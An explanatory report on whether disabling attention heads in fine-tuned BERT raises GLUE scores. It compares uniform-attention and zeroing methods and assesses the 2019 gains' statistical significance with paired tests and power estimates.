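# Does disabling attention heads improve fine-tuned BERT?

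## What does it mean to disable an attention head in BERT?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text. Google researchers introduced it in 2018, and it soon became a common starting point for tasks such as classifying a sentence or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel to mix information between the words of an input. Disabling a head means cancelling its learned behaviour in a trained model without retraining the rest.

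*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reported that, on seven language tasks, disabling some heads raised BERT's scores, by up to 1.2 points for one head and 3.2 points for a whole layer. One would expect disabling heads to make a model worse or, at best, leave it unchanged. What these gains mean depends partly on what the researchers removed, because there is more than one way to disable a head.

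### Pre-training, fine-tuning and checkpoints

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and 110 million parameters (or weights), which are the numbers that training sets. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer then updates these vectors. A special token, [CLS], opens every input, and another, [SEP], marks the end of each sentence in it.

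BERT's training has two stages. For the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a placeholder, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This masking of words is unrelated to the masking of heads. The model also learned to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text.

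In the second stage, fine-tuning, the pre-trained model learns one task from labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues added a single new output layer, which turns the final vector of the [CLS] token into a score for each possible answer. For a task with two answers, this layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the other weights, including those inside the attention heads. For the GLUE tasks, Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data in batches of 32 examples and used the best of four learning rates. Kovaleva and colleagues kept the batch size and the three passes.

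Fine-tuning is partly random. The new output layer starts from random values, the training examples come in a random order, and dropout, a standard precaution against overfitting, sets random parts of the computation to zero during training. A number called the random seed determines these choices. A fine-tuning run is one round of training with its own seed, and the checkpoint is the set of weights at the end of the run. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several restarts from the same pre-trained weights and kept the best one. A given head starts every run with the same weights but ends each with somewhat different ones, so a score with that head disabled is, strictly, a measurement on one checkpoint.

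### What one head computes

BERT's layers follow the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation under the name Transformer. Take an input of $L$ tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$. From each vector the head computes three shorter ones by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In BERT-base each has 768 / 12 = 64 numbers. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much weight token $j$ gets when the head updates token $i$:

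$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by the square root of 64 keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

The head then adds up the value vectors according to these weights, and a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$, brings the result back to 768 numbers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged this into a form that is handy for thinking about disabling. If $f(x_j) = v_j W^O$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output projection, the head's output for token $i$ is

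$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

A head's contribution depends on both the weights $\alpha$ and the vectors $f(x)$ they multiply, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little.

The 12 heads of a layer work side by side, and the layer adds their outputs together. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step as joining the heads' results end to end and projecting them once, but as Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, point out, the sum is equivalent. They also put a switch $\xi_h$ in front of each head $h$, with the value 1 for an active head and 0 for a masked one. With the switches in place, and bias terms in the output projection left aside, the attention part of a layer computes

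$$x_i' = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\, \text{head}_h(i)\Big)$$

The $x_i$ inside the brackets is the residual connection. Because of it, the heads add to the token's old vector rather than replace it. LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector independently of the other tokens, and it has its own residual connection.

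### Uniform attention and zeroing

Michel and colleagues disabled a head by zeroing, which means setting the head's switch to 0 so that zeros replace its output. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) masked heads in the same way in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*.

Kovaleva and colleagues did something else. They left the head running but set every weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to $1/L$, so that each token counts equally. Their stated aim was to cancel the learned attention pattern while "maintaining the information flow of the original model". Under uniform attention the head's output becomes

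$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} f(x_j)$$

which is the plain average of the projected value vectors. It still depends on the input, because different sentences have different averages. It no longer depends on $i$: every token in the sentence receives the same vector from this head. The query and key matrices have become idle, while the value matrix and the output projection go on working.

An invented example with three tokens shows the difference. Let the input be [CLS], "dull", [SEP], and let the projected value vectors have two numbers instead of 768: (3, 0) for [CLS], (0, 6) for "dull" and (0, 0) for [SEP]. Suppose that the [CLS] query and the three keys give scores of 0, 2 and 1 after the division. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head then sends [CLS] the vector

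0.09 × (3, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 6) + 0.24 × (0, 0) = (0.27, 4.02),

which is mostly information about the word "dull". Uniform attention replaces the three weights with 1/3 each, and the output becomes (1, 2). Zeroing makes it (0, 0). If the old vector of [CLS] was (1, 1), the sum before normalization is (1.27, 5.02) with the head intact, (2, 3) under uniform attention and (1, 1) under zeroing, other heads aside.

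For this head both methods do real damage to the signal. With the same value vectors but other learned weights, the two methods come apart:

| Learned weights on [CLS], "dull", [SEP] | Intact output | Uniform attention | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 (mostly on one word) | (0.27, 4.02) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 (spread evenly) | (0.90, 2.16) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 (mostly on [SEP]) | (0.15, 0.30) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

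The head with evenly spread weights already computes something close to an average, so uniform attention hardly changes its output, while zeroing removes a sizeable contribution. The [SEP] head's intact output is almost zero, so zeroing it changes very little, but uniform attention makes the vector it sends to [CLS] several times longer. "Disabling" this head with uniform attention therefore increases a contribution that the trained model had kept small.

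Both kinds of head exist in BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word, so their output is roughly an unordered average of the sentence. Heads that put most of their weight on [SEP] are also common. Kobayashi and colleagues examined them in pre-trained BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Across heads and inputs, larger weights on [SEP] tended to multiply shorter vectors $f(x)$ (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). They took this as support for an earlier idea that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", which lets a head contribute nothing when it has no useful information to add.

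Kobayashi and colleagues did not disable any heads, and their model had not been fine-tuned, so any conclusion from their measurements about a fine-tuned model's scores is an inference. Still, it seems fairly safe to infer that zeroing a head and making its attention uniform can give different results. A model that improves when a head's attention is made uniform would not necessarily improve if the head were zeroed, and uniform attention could do harm even in a head that can be zeroed safely. Any comparison of the 2019 result with later work has to allow for this, because much of that work used zeroing.

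*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) instead replaced the attention matrices of pre-trained models with constant ones, which don't depend on the input. For a given input length, uniform attention is a special case of this, but a constant matrix can also be uneven and keep a fixed preference, such as always attending to the previous token.

### Disabling a whole layer

Kovaleva and colleagues also applied uniform attention to all 12 heads of a layer at once, which leaves much of the model's computation in place. The residual connection still carries every token's old vector forward. The feed-forward network still runs, and it has about twice as many weights as the attention part of the layer (4.7 million against 2.4 million, calculated from the published dimensions). The 132 heads in the other 11 layers keep their learned patterns. Even in the affected layer, each token still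 receives a summary of the whole sentence, which is the sum of 12 averages. But the layer can no longer send different information to different tokens, for instance by linking a pronoun to the noun it refers to.

Zeroing all 12 heads would go further, because no information would pass between tokens in that layer. Each vector would go through normalization and the feed-forward network on its own. Neither method retrains the remaining weights, so the feed-forward network and all later layers still have the weights they learned while the disabled heads were active.

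### The tasks

The scores come from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Kovaleva and colleagues used seven of them. They left out WNLI, a pronoun task, because it is so small, and CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, because they had doubts about its methodology.

Four of the seven tasks are yes-or-no questions about inference or paraphrase between two passages. In one pair from RTE, the first text is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", the second is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the right answer is that the second does not follow from the first. The sizes below come from the dataset card *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The catalogue of TensorFlow,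 a machine-learning library, lists the same sizes.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Official GLUE metric | Training examples | Development examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | Accuracy | 2,490 | 277 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from online news mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 3,668 | 408 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences, on a scale up to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 5,749 | 1,500 |
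| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy | 67,349 | 872 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | Accuracy | 104,743 | 5,463 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 363,846 | 40,430 |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy | 392,702 | 9,815 |

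The MNLI development figure is for the "matched" section, whose texts come from the same kinds of sources as the training data. Older papers can differ a little on QNLI because Wang and colleagues replaced an early release that allowed an easier solution. Devlin and colleagues list 108,000 training examples for QNLI.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases it found. Wang and colleagues report F1 alongside accuracy for MRPC and QQP because the classes are uneven. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" gets about 68% accuracy. In STS-B, the model predicts a number rather than a category, and the official metrics measure how well the predicted scores track the human ones. Kovaleva and colleagues nevertheless label their STS-B metric "Acc", so it is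 somewhat unclear what a gain of a tenth of a point on that task means.

GLUE scores test predictions only through its website, so most studies of disabled heads, including those by Kovaleva et al. and Prasanna et al., report results on the development set, which contains labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Tasks with little training data also tend to have little development data, and RTE and MRPC have the least of both among the seven tasks. SST-2 is an exception, with 67,349 training examples but only 872 development examples. STS-B has far fewer training examples than SST-2 but more development examples. On RTE, which has the least training data, a single changed answer moves accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point.

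## What gains were reported in 2019?

Kovaleva and colleagues published their study in November 2019 in the proceedings of EMNLP-IJCNLP, a conference on language processing. Most of it is about what BERT's heads attend to. For instance, the researchers sorted heads by the shape of their attention patterns and looked for heads that follow grammatical or semantic relations. In the last experiment, they disabled heads to find out how much individual heads matter for each task.

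### How the experiment worked

Kovaleva and colleagues used bert-base-uncased, the version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. They chose it over the larger BERT because they considered its performance competitive and found it easier to interpret, as it has fewer layers and heads. They fine-tuned it on each of the seven GLUE tasks and scored the result on the development set. Then they disabled one head at a time by making its attention uniform, and scored the model again. With 144 heads and seven tasks, this gave 1,008 single-head scores. Doing the same with whole layers gave another 84.

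They published these scores as heatmaps, with a line marking the score of the intact model. The text quotes only a few of the numbers:

| What they disabled | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head, task with the largest gain | MRPC | +1.2 |
| Best single head, task with the smallest gain | STS-B | +0.1 |
| A random head, on average | MRPC, RTE | A gain of unstated size |
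| All 12 heads of layer 1 | RTE | +3.2 |
| All 12 heads of a layer, probably layer 1 | QNLI, MNLI | A loss of up to 0.2 |

On all seven tasks, disabling some heads raised the score and disabling others lowered it. The text does not identify the heads behind the best gains or specify whether the 1.2 points on MRPC are accuracy or F1. If they are accuracy, the gain is about five more sentence pairs classified correctly out of the 408 in the development set. The 3.2-point gain on RTE is nine more out of 277.

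The RTE gain of 3.2 points amounts to only nine examples, but it is large compared with the gain from fine-tuning. Pre-trained BERT scored 52.7 on RTE without fine-tuning and 64.6 with it, a gain of 11.9 points. Making attention uniform in one layer of the fine-tuned model therefore added more than a quarter as much as fine-tuning had.

The figure for QNLI and MNLI is ambiguous. It comes right after the sentence about the first layer on RTE, so it probably describes how disabling the first layer's learned attention affected performance on these two tasks. It could also mean that disabling any one layer lowered performance on either task by at most 0.2 points, which would be a much stronger result.

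On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. This is in one way more striking than the gain from the best head, because it doesn't depend on picking the best of 144 candidates. But all 144 comparisons use the same score for the intact model. If that checkpoint happened to score a little low on these few hundred examples, most slightly altered versions of it would look better.

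The same experiment also showed that the models fine-tuned on STS-B and RTE both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. Kovaleva and colleagues examined these heads' attention on a random set of inputs and found high weights on words that occur in both sentences. They took this to mean that comparing two sentences word by word is a solid strategy for these tasks. They found no similar explanation for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

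Two other heads had looked promising because, in pre-trained BERT, they linked words that describe an event or state to the people or things involved, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this kind of information, even though some of its heads seem to carry it.

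They read their results as evidence that BERT-base is heavily overparametrized, meaning it has many more weights than these tasks require. They wrote that certain heads hurt performance, and listed disabling heads among the paper's contributions as a "frustratingly simple" way to improve the model. For future work, they suggested pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained network, and searching for the best smaller architecture.

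### What the paper does not report

The paper gives one score for each head and task and does not mention repeated fine-tuning runs or random seeds, so each heatmap appears to describe a single checkpoint. Kovaleva and colleagues call the 3.2-point gain on RTE a "significant boost", but they report no significance test for this or any other gain.

The paper also does not mention a separate selection set. It apparently chooses the best head by development score and reports that head's gain on the same examples. This matters more for the 1.2- and 3.2-point gains than for the average over all heads, because each of those gains is the best of many results.

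Two smaller omissions make the numbers harder to interpret. The first is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Devlin and colleagues tuned it separately for each task. Kovaleva and colleagues say they followed the original settings, but they give only the batch size and the number of passes over the training data.

It is also unclear how many development examples the disabling scores are based on. Kovaleva and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each of the four tasks with larger development sets (QQP, QNLI, MNLI and STS-B) to measure how attention changes during fine-tuning. They don't say whether the disabling scores come from these samples or from the full sets. A loss of 0.2 points on MNLI would be two examples in the sample or about 20 in the full set.

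A reader can't tell from the paper how much the scores would have changed for other reasons, such as a different seed, though the reported gains may still be correct.

### Were the fine-tuned models weak?

Almost any change may improve a badly trained model, so the intact models' scores matter. The table compares them with the scores Devlin and colleagues published for BERT-base.

| Task | Metric | Intact model in the 2019 study, development set | BERT-base in the 2018 paper, test set | Difference |
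|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | F1 | 87.9 | 88.9 | −1.0 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 92.0 | 93.5 | −1.5 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 64.6 | 66.4 | −1.8 |
| STS-B | "Acc" in 2019, Spearman correlation in 2018 | 82.7 | 85.8 | −3.1 |
| MNLI (matched) | Accuracy | 78.6 | 84.6 | −6.0 |
| QQP | F1 | 65.2 | 71.2 | −6.0 |
| QNLI | Accuracy | 84.4 | 90.5 | −6.1 |

For MRPC and QQP, Kovaleva and colleagues also give accuracy: 82.3 and 78.6.

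The comparison is rough because the two columns give scores on different examples. Kovaleva and colleagues offer this as the reason their scores differ from the original ones. It may well explain the gaps on MRPC, SST-2 and RTE, since a point or two means little on sets this small. It doesn't explain the six-point gap on MNLI well, because at about 80% accuracy the standard error is roughly 1.3 points with 1,000 examples and about 0.4 with the full development set. The gap on QNLI is harder to judge because Devlin and colleagues may have used the early, easier release of that dataset.

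Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP and ranked the heads in each layer by how well their attention reproduces the phrase structure of sentences. With the seven lowest-ranked heads in every layer zeroed, 84 of 144 in total, the model still got more than 80% of the development examples right. That is higher than the 78.6% that Kovaleva and colleagues' QQP model got with all its heads intact.

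The MNLI and QQP models seem to have been weak for BERT-base, and the QNLI model probably was too. An unsuitable learning rate may be the reason, but readers can't check this from the paper.

Weak training can't fully explain the main result, though, because the largest gains came on MRPC and RTE, where the intact models were close to normal. On MNLI and QNLI, where there was most room for improvement, the layer result in the text is a small loss.

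In practice, someone who wanted a better RTE classifier in 2019 might have gained as much from tuning the learning rate as from disabling attention. The RTE model reached 67.8 with the first layer disabled, and the MRPC model reached an F1 of 89.1 with the best head disabled, if the 1.2-point gain is in F1. Devlin and colleagues got about the same scores from an ordinary BERT-base with a tuned learning rate: 66.4 on RTE and 88.9 on MRPC.

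### Zeroing single heads: BERT and a translation model

Michel and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and published it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They also used the uncased BERT-base, but for this test they fine-tuned it only on MNLI. They zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, instead of making its attention uniform, and measured accuracy on the matched development set.

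Removing a single attention head from fine-tuned BERT hardly changed accuracy in most cases and raised it in a few. In a March 2020 post about the work, Michel and colleagues called it surprising that very few heads had any real effect. The paper shows the BERT results as a histogram, without reporting how many removals raised accuracy or whether any single increase was statistically significant.

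They also zeroed all but one head in a layer, keeping the head that gave the best score, which is the closest they came to disabling a whole layer. In BERT, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.96 points in layer 9 to a gain of 0.10 in layer 2. Accuracy rose slightly in three of the 12 layers, but by their test none of the changes, up or down, was significant at p < 0.01.

Michel and colleagues' second model, which translates English into French, gave a clearer result. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, has 6 layers of 16 heads, 96 in all. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. To test whether a change in score was significant, they compared the intact and masked models on 1,000 random resamples of the test sentences.

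The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU. Zeroing a single head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) in 8 of 96 cases, where chance alone would produce about one. Four of these changes were increases of 0.15 to 0.24 BLEU. The largest loss was 0.53. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, and mentioned the increases only as a surprising detail.

Of the 96 removals in their table, 71 raised BLEU at least slightly, 22 lowered it, and 3 left it unchanged to two decimals. The average change was a gain of about 0.03. They did not calculate these totals or the average themselves. In this model, too, removing a random head helped on average, although the gain was too small to notice in a translation. As on MRPC and RTE, every comparison uses the same score for the intact model, so the 71 increases are not independent evidence.

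This supports the BERT result by making it more credible that a trained Transformer can contain heads whose removal raises a score. The evidence includes a significance test, but it comes from translation. MNLI is the only task on which both groups tested BERT's heads one at a time, and neither reports a large gain there. Michel and colleagues did not zero single heads on RTE or MRPC, so their experiment is not evidence about the size of the gains on those tasks.

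The group was also more open about the weakness of such experiments, warning in the paper that its single-head results hold for specific and rather small test sets. The post adds that these results come from looking at the test set in hindsight. The group followed up with checks on other data.

### How the claim spread

The Text Machine Lab at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which produced the paper, summarized it in a blog post that TOPBOTS republished. The post contains the same heatmap of single heads but makes a broader claim about it. The paper says that disabling a random head helps on average for some tasks, and names MRPC and RTE. The post says that the pattern varies between tasks, but "on average we are better off removing a random head". A reader would take this as a claim about BERT on GLUE in general.

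The published numbers don't support such a general statement. The paper claims an average gain only for "some tasks", and the two it names, MRPC and RTE, have the smallest development sets of the seven. The average over all seven tasks could still be positive if those two raise it, and perhaps the post means that, but such an average wouldn't show whether to disable heads in a model for MNLI.

The post also explains the result more fully than the paper does. Because disabling a head did not lower the score in most cases, the post suggests that many heads have "functional duplicates", so the model can do without one head because the same information is available elsewhere. This is a reasonable explanation for heads whose removal changes nothing, but it does not explain a gain, since removing a head with a perfect duplicate would leave the score unchanged. The post also acknowledges that disabling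 one head at a time can miss important heads that have a backup. Ruling this out would require trying every combination of heads, which is not feasible.

Three of the paper's four authors repeated the claim in a 2020 survey of more than 150 studies of BERT. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) wrote that some heads and layers are "not only redundant" but also harmful to performance, depending on the task. They cited three 2019 studies as evidence that disabling heads can improve performance: their own on GLUE, one by Michel and colleagues on translation, and one on text summarization. They did not give the sizes of the gains or mention that the GLUE result was not based on repeated runs or checked with a significance test.

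"Harmful" is a stronger word than the experiment justifies. Calling a head harmful requires reason to think the model would do better without it on new examples of the task. Kovaleva and colleagues showed only that the score rose on the development examples they looked at, apparently for one checkpoint per task.

This is odd, because Rogers and colleagues raise such problems elsewhere in the survey. They complain that new models often claim marginal gains and that significance tests are very rare. They also note that the performance of fine-tuned BERT varies considerably with the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data, so a reported improvement may lie within that variation. But they make these points about new models and training methods, and don't apply them to disabling heads. There they caution instead that if the same information exists in several places,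 removing one component can't show where the model keeps it.

### Later repetitions

We found no later study that repeats the single-head experiment on GLUE, although one may exist. Such a study would disable each of BERT's 144 heads in turn on tasks like MRPC and RTE, ideally with several fine-tuning runs, and report how many heads raise the score when disabled. The closest work differs in at least one important respect.

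Luo used two of the same tasks, QQP and MNLI, but zeroed heads in all 12 layers at once, so every test removed at least 12 heads. The experiment tested whether heads that track phrase structure matter more than others, and in BERT they did. On QQP, accuracy was more than ten points lower after zeroing the seven heads per layer ranked best at tracking phrase structure than after zeroing the seven ranked worst.

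*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) disabled heads both by zeroing them and by making their attention uniform, but it tested BERT-large on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and disabled whole types of heads together. Zeroing all "vertical" heads, in which every position in the input attends to the same few tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. Making the attention of another type uniform lowered it by less than 10%. These losses come from disabling many heads at once, so they neither confirm nor contradict a gain from disabling one.

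More recent work has moved on to models that generate text. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, October 2026) comes closest to a proper test of the 2019 claim. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether removing a few heads can improve a language model on a given task without retraining. They used three models of about 3 billion weights each and four tasks, including arithmetic and programming. For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn on one set of examples, kept the ten best candidates, tried these in groups of up to three, and measured the best group on separate examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.3 to 13.1 points.

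Nguyen and colleagues claim this only for the settings they tested, not for every model and task. Their list of earlier cases in which removing heads helped starts in 2023 and omits the BERT result. It includes *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which zeroed single heads in four layers of a language model and found that removing certain heads can improve its mathematical reasoning.

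These findings make the general idea behind the 2019 claim more plausible than it was at the time, but they are weaker evidence about BERT itself. Nguyen and colleagues studied general-purpose models that use the same heads for many tasks, so a head that helps with one task could easily interfere with another. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the task they tested it on, which probably reduced such conflicts.

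## Could chance alone produce gains of this size?

A development score comes from a limited number of examples, so chance can raise or lower it. The size of this effect depends on the size of the development set and on how many answers change when a head or layer is disabled. Chance can also produce a larger best score when researchers try more heads and layers. The error margins and significance tests below are this report's own calculations from the scores that Kovaleva and colleagues published.

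### What one example is worth

The 3.2-point gain on RTE amounts to nine more correct answers out of 277. The 1.2-point gain on MRPC amounts to five more out of 408 if the figure is accuracy, or probably six to eight if it is F1, judging by the intact model's accuracy and F1.

The standard error measures how much luck a score may contain. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent examples it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

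The intact RTE model scored 64.6% on 277 examples, which gives a standard error of about 2.9 points. A score is usually within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. This model's true accuracy could be from about 59% to 70%, and the 67.8% it reached with the first layer disabled is well inside that range.

| Task | Development examples | One example, in points | Standard error of the intact model's accuracy, in points |
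|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| MRPC | 408 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The table omits STS-B because its answers aren't simply right or wrong. If the scores for QNLI, MNLI and QQP come from samples of 1,000 examples, their standard errors are 1.1 to 1.3 points. Whether or not they do, the largest gains were on the two tasks with the least precise scores.

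The usual formula for error bars can be inaccurate on small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more accurate when $N$ is small. For the RTE model, the Wilson interval runs from 58.8% to 70.0% and the usual one from 59.0% to 70.3%, so the correction is slight with 277 examples. The main problem with RTE is that the interval is 11 points wide. Bowyer and colleagues also note that the usual formula doesn't apply to F1, which is not an average over examples.

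### Fixed and broken answers

These intervals alone don't show that the gain on RTE is noise, because the intact and masked models answered the same 277 examples. An example that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the models had answered different sets of 277 examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and a gain of 3.2 points would be unremarkable.

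Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The number of questions required under a standard formula for unpaired scores was a median of 2.15 times the number from the paired calculation.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers. It uses only the discordant examples, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Here, those are the answers that the mask changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better.

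If the mask makes no real difference, each discordant example is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. With $n$ discordant examples, $b$ of them fixed and more fixed than broken, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

This is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the mask has no real effect. A net gain of nine can come from very different splits:

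| Fixed | Broken | Answers changed | p-value | Chance that the best of 12 such layers gains nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 | 2% |
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.035 | 19% |
| 15 | 6 | 21 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 24 | 15 | 39 | about 0.20 | 72% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that no layer has a real effect, that each layer changes the same number of answers, and that the layers behave independently.

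The 3.2-point gain can be fairly strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how many correct answers disabling the layer broke. It passes the customary 0.05 threshold only if that number is at most four (13 fixed and 4 broken gives p = 0.049). Kovaleva and colleagues don't publish these counts, and the two accuracies aren't enough to work them out.

The counts matter less on MRPC. If the gain is in accuracy, the best possible case is five errors fixed and none introduced, which gives p = 0.06. That is not significant at 0.05, even if a researcher had picked that one head in advance. If the gain is in F1, six to eight errors fixed and none introduced would give p-values between 0.03 and 0.008.

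Compressing a language model, like disabling a head, alters a trained model without changing its task, so research on compression gives some indication of how many answers such a change breaks while fixing others. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and an altered version of it. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was the same in 145 comparisons, but some answers had still changed in 128 of those.

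If the number of changed answers were five times the net gain of nine, 45 answers would have changed, with 27 fixed and 18 broken, and the p-value would be about 0.23. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the ratio describes typical comparisons, whereas the RTE figure is the most favourable of 12 layers. Results picked for a large net gain tend to have fewer changes that cancel out. Still, a layer that fixes nine answers without breaking any would be unusual.

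*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports McNemar tests on a test set of almost the same size (268 questions). Leads of 1.7 and 2.2 points between models were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.16), while a lead of 9.5 points clearly was.

### Twelve layers and seven tasks

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, a mask with no effect passes the test up to one time in 20, so someone who tests many masks should expect some to pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

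For the 12 layers on RTE, the significance threshold becomes 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. A result with nine answers fixed and none broken barely passes (p = 0.0039), but even ten fixed is not enough if one is broken (p = 0.012).

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled layers on seven tasks, though, which makes 84 layer-task pairs and a significance threshold of 0.0006. A net gain of nine answers can't meet that threshold, however many were fixed and broken. Meeting it would take at least 12 fixed answers with none broken, a gain of 4.3 points. Correcting for all 84 pairs seems fairer, since nothing in the paper suggests they singled out RTE beforehand.

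The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as masks on one checkpoint surely do, so a result that fails it may still be real. But large effects still pass. *ProtStructQA* (2026), which tests language models on questions about protein structures, applied the correction to 80 comparisons, with nearly the same threshold (0.000625), and 65 of them remained significant.

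The significance threshold is even stricter for single heads, at 0.00035 when 144 heads are tested on one task. To meet it on MRPC, disabling a head would have to correct 13 wrong answers without introducing any new errors, a gain of 3.2 points. The reported gain was five answers, perhaps eight.

### How large a gain can GLUE detect?

A real gain can fail a strict test if the development set is too small to reveal it. Card, Henderson and colleagues studied this problem for GLUE in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They estimated statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. The usual minimum is 80%.

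Card and colleagues obtained the test-set predictions of ten strong models and measured how often pairs of them agreed. They used these agreement rates to estimate the smallest improvement that a comparison with the best model of the time could detect with 80% power. They also collected the improvements claimed in published papers.

| Task | Test examples | Smallest improvement detectable with 80% power (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
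|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate statistical power. Most of the papers had reported no significance test. They suggested that it might be time to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

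These figures are for test sets. Kovaleva and colleagues used development sets, which are about a quarter the size of the test set for MRPC and less than a tenth for RTE. The smallest detectable improvement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so at the same rates of disagreement it would be roughly 3.3 points on the MRPC development set and 4.0 on RTE. The 2019 gains were smaller, at 1.2 points on MRPC and 3.2 on RTE.

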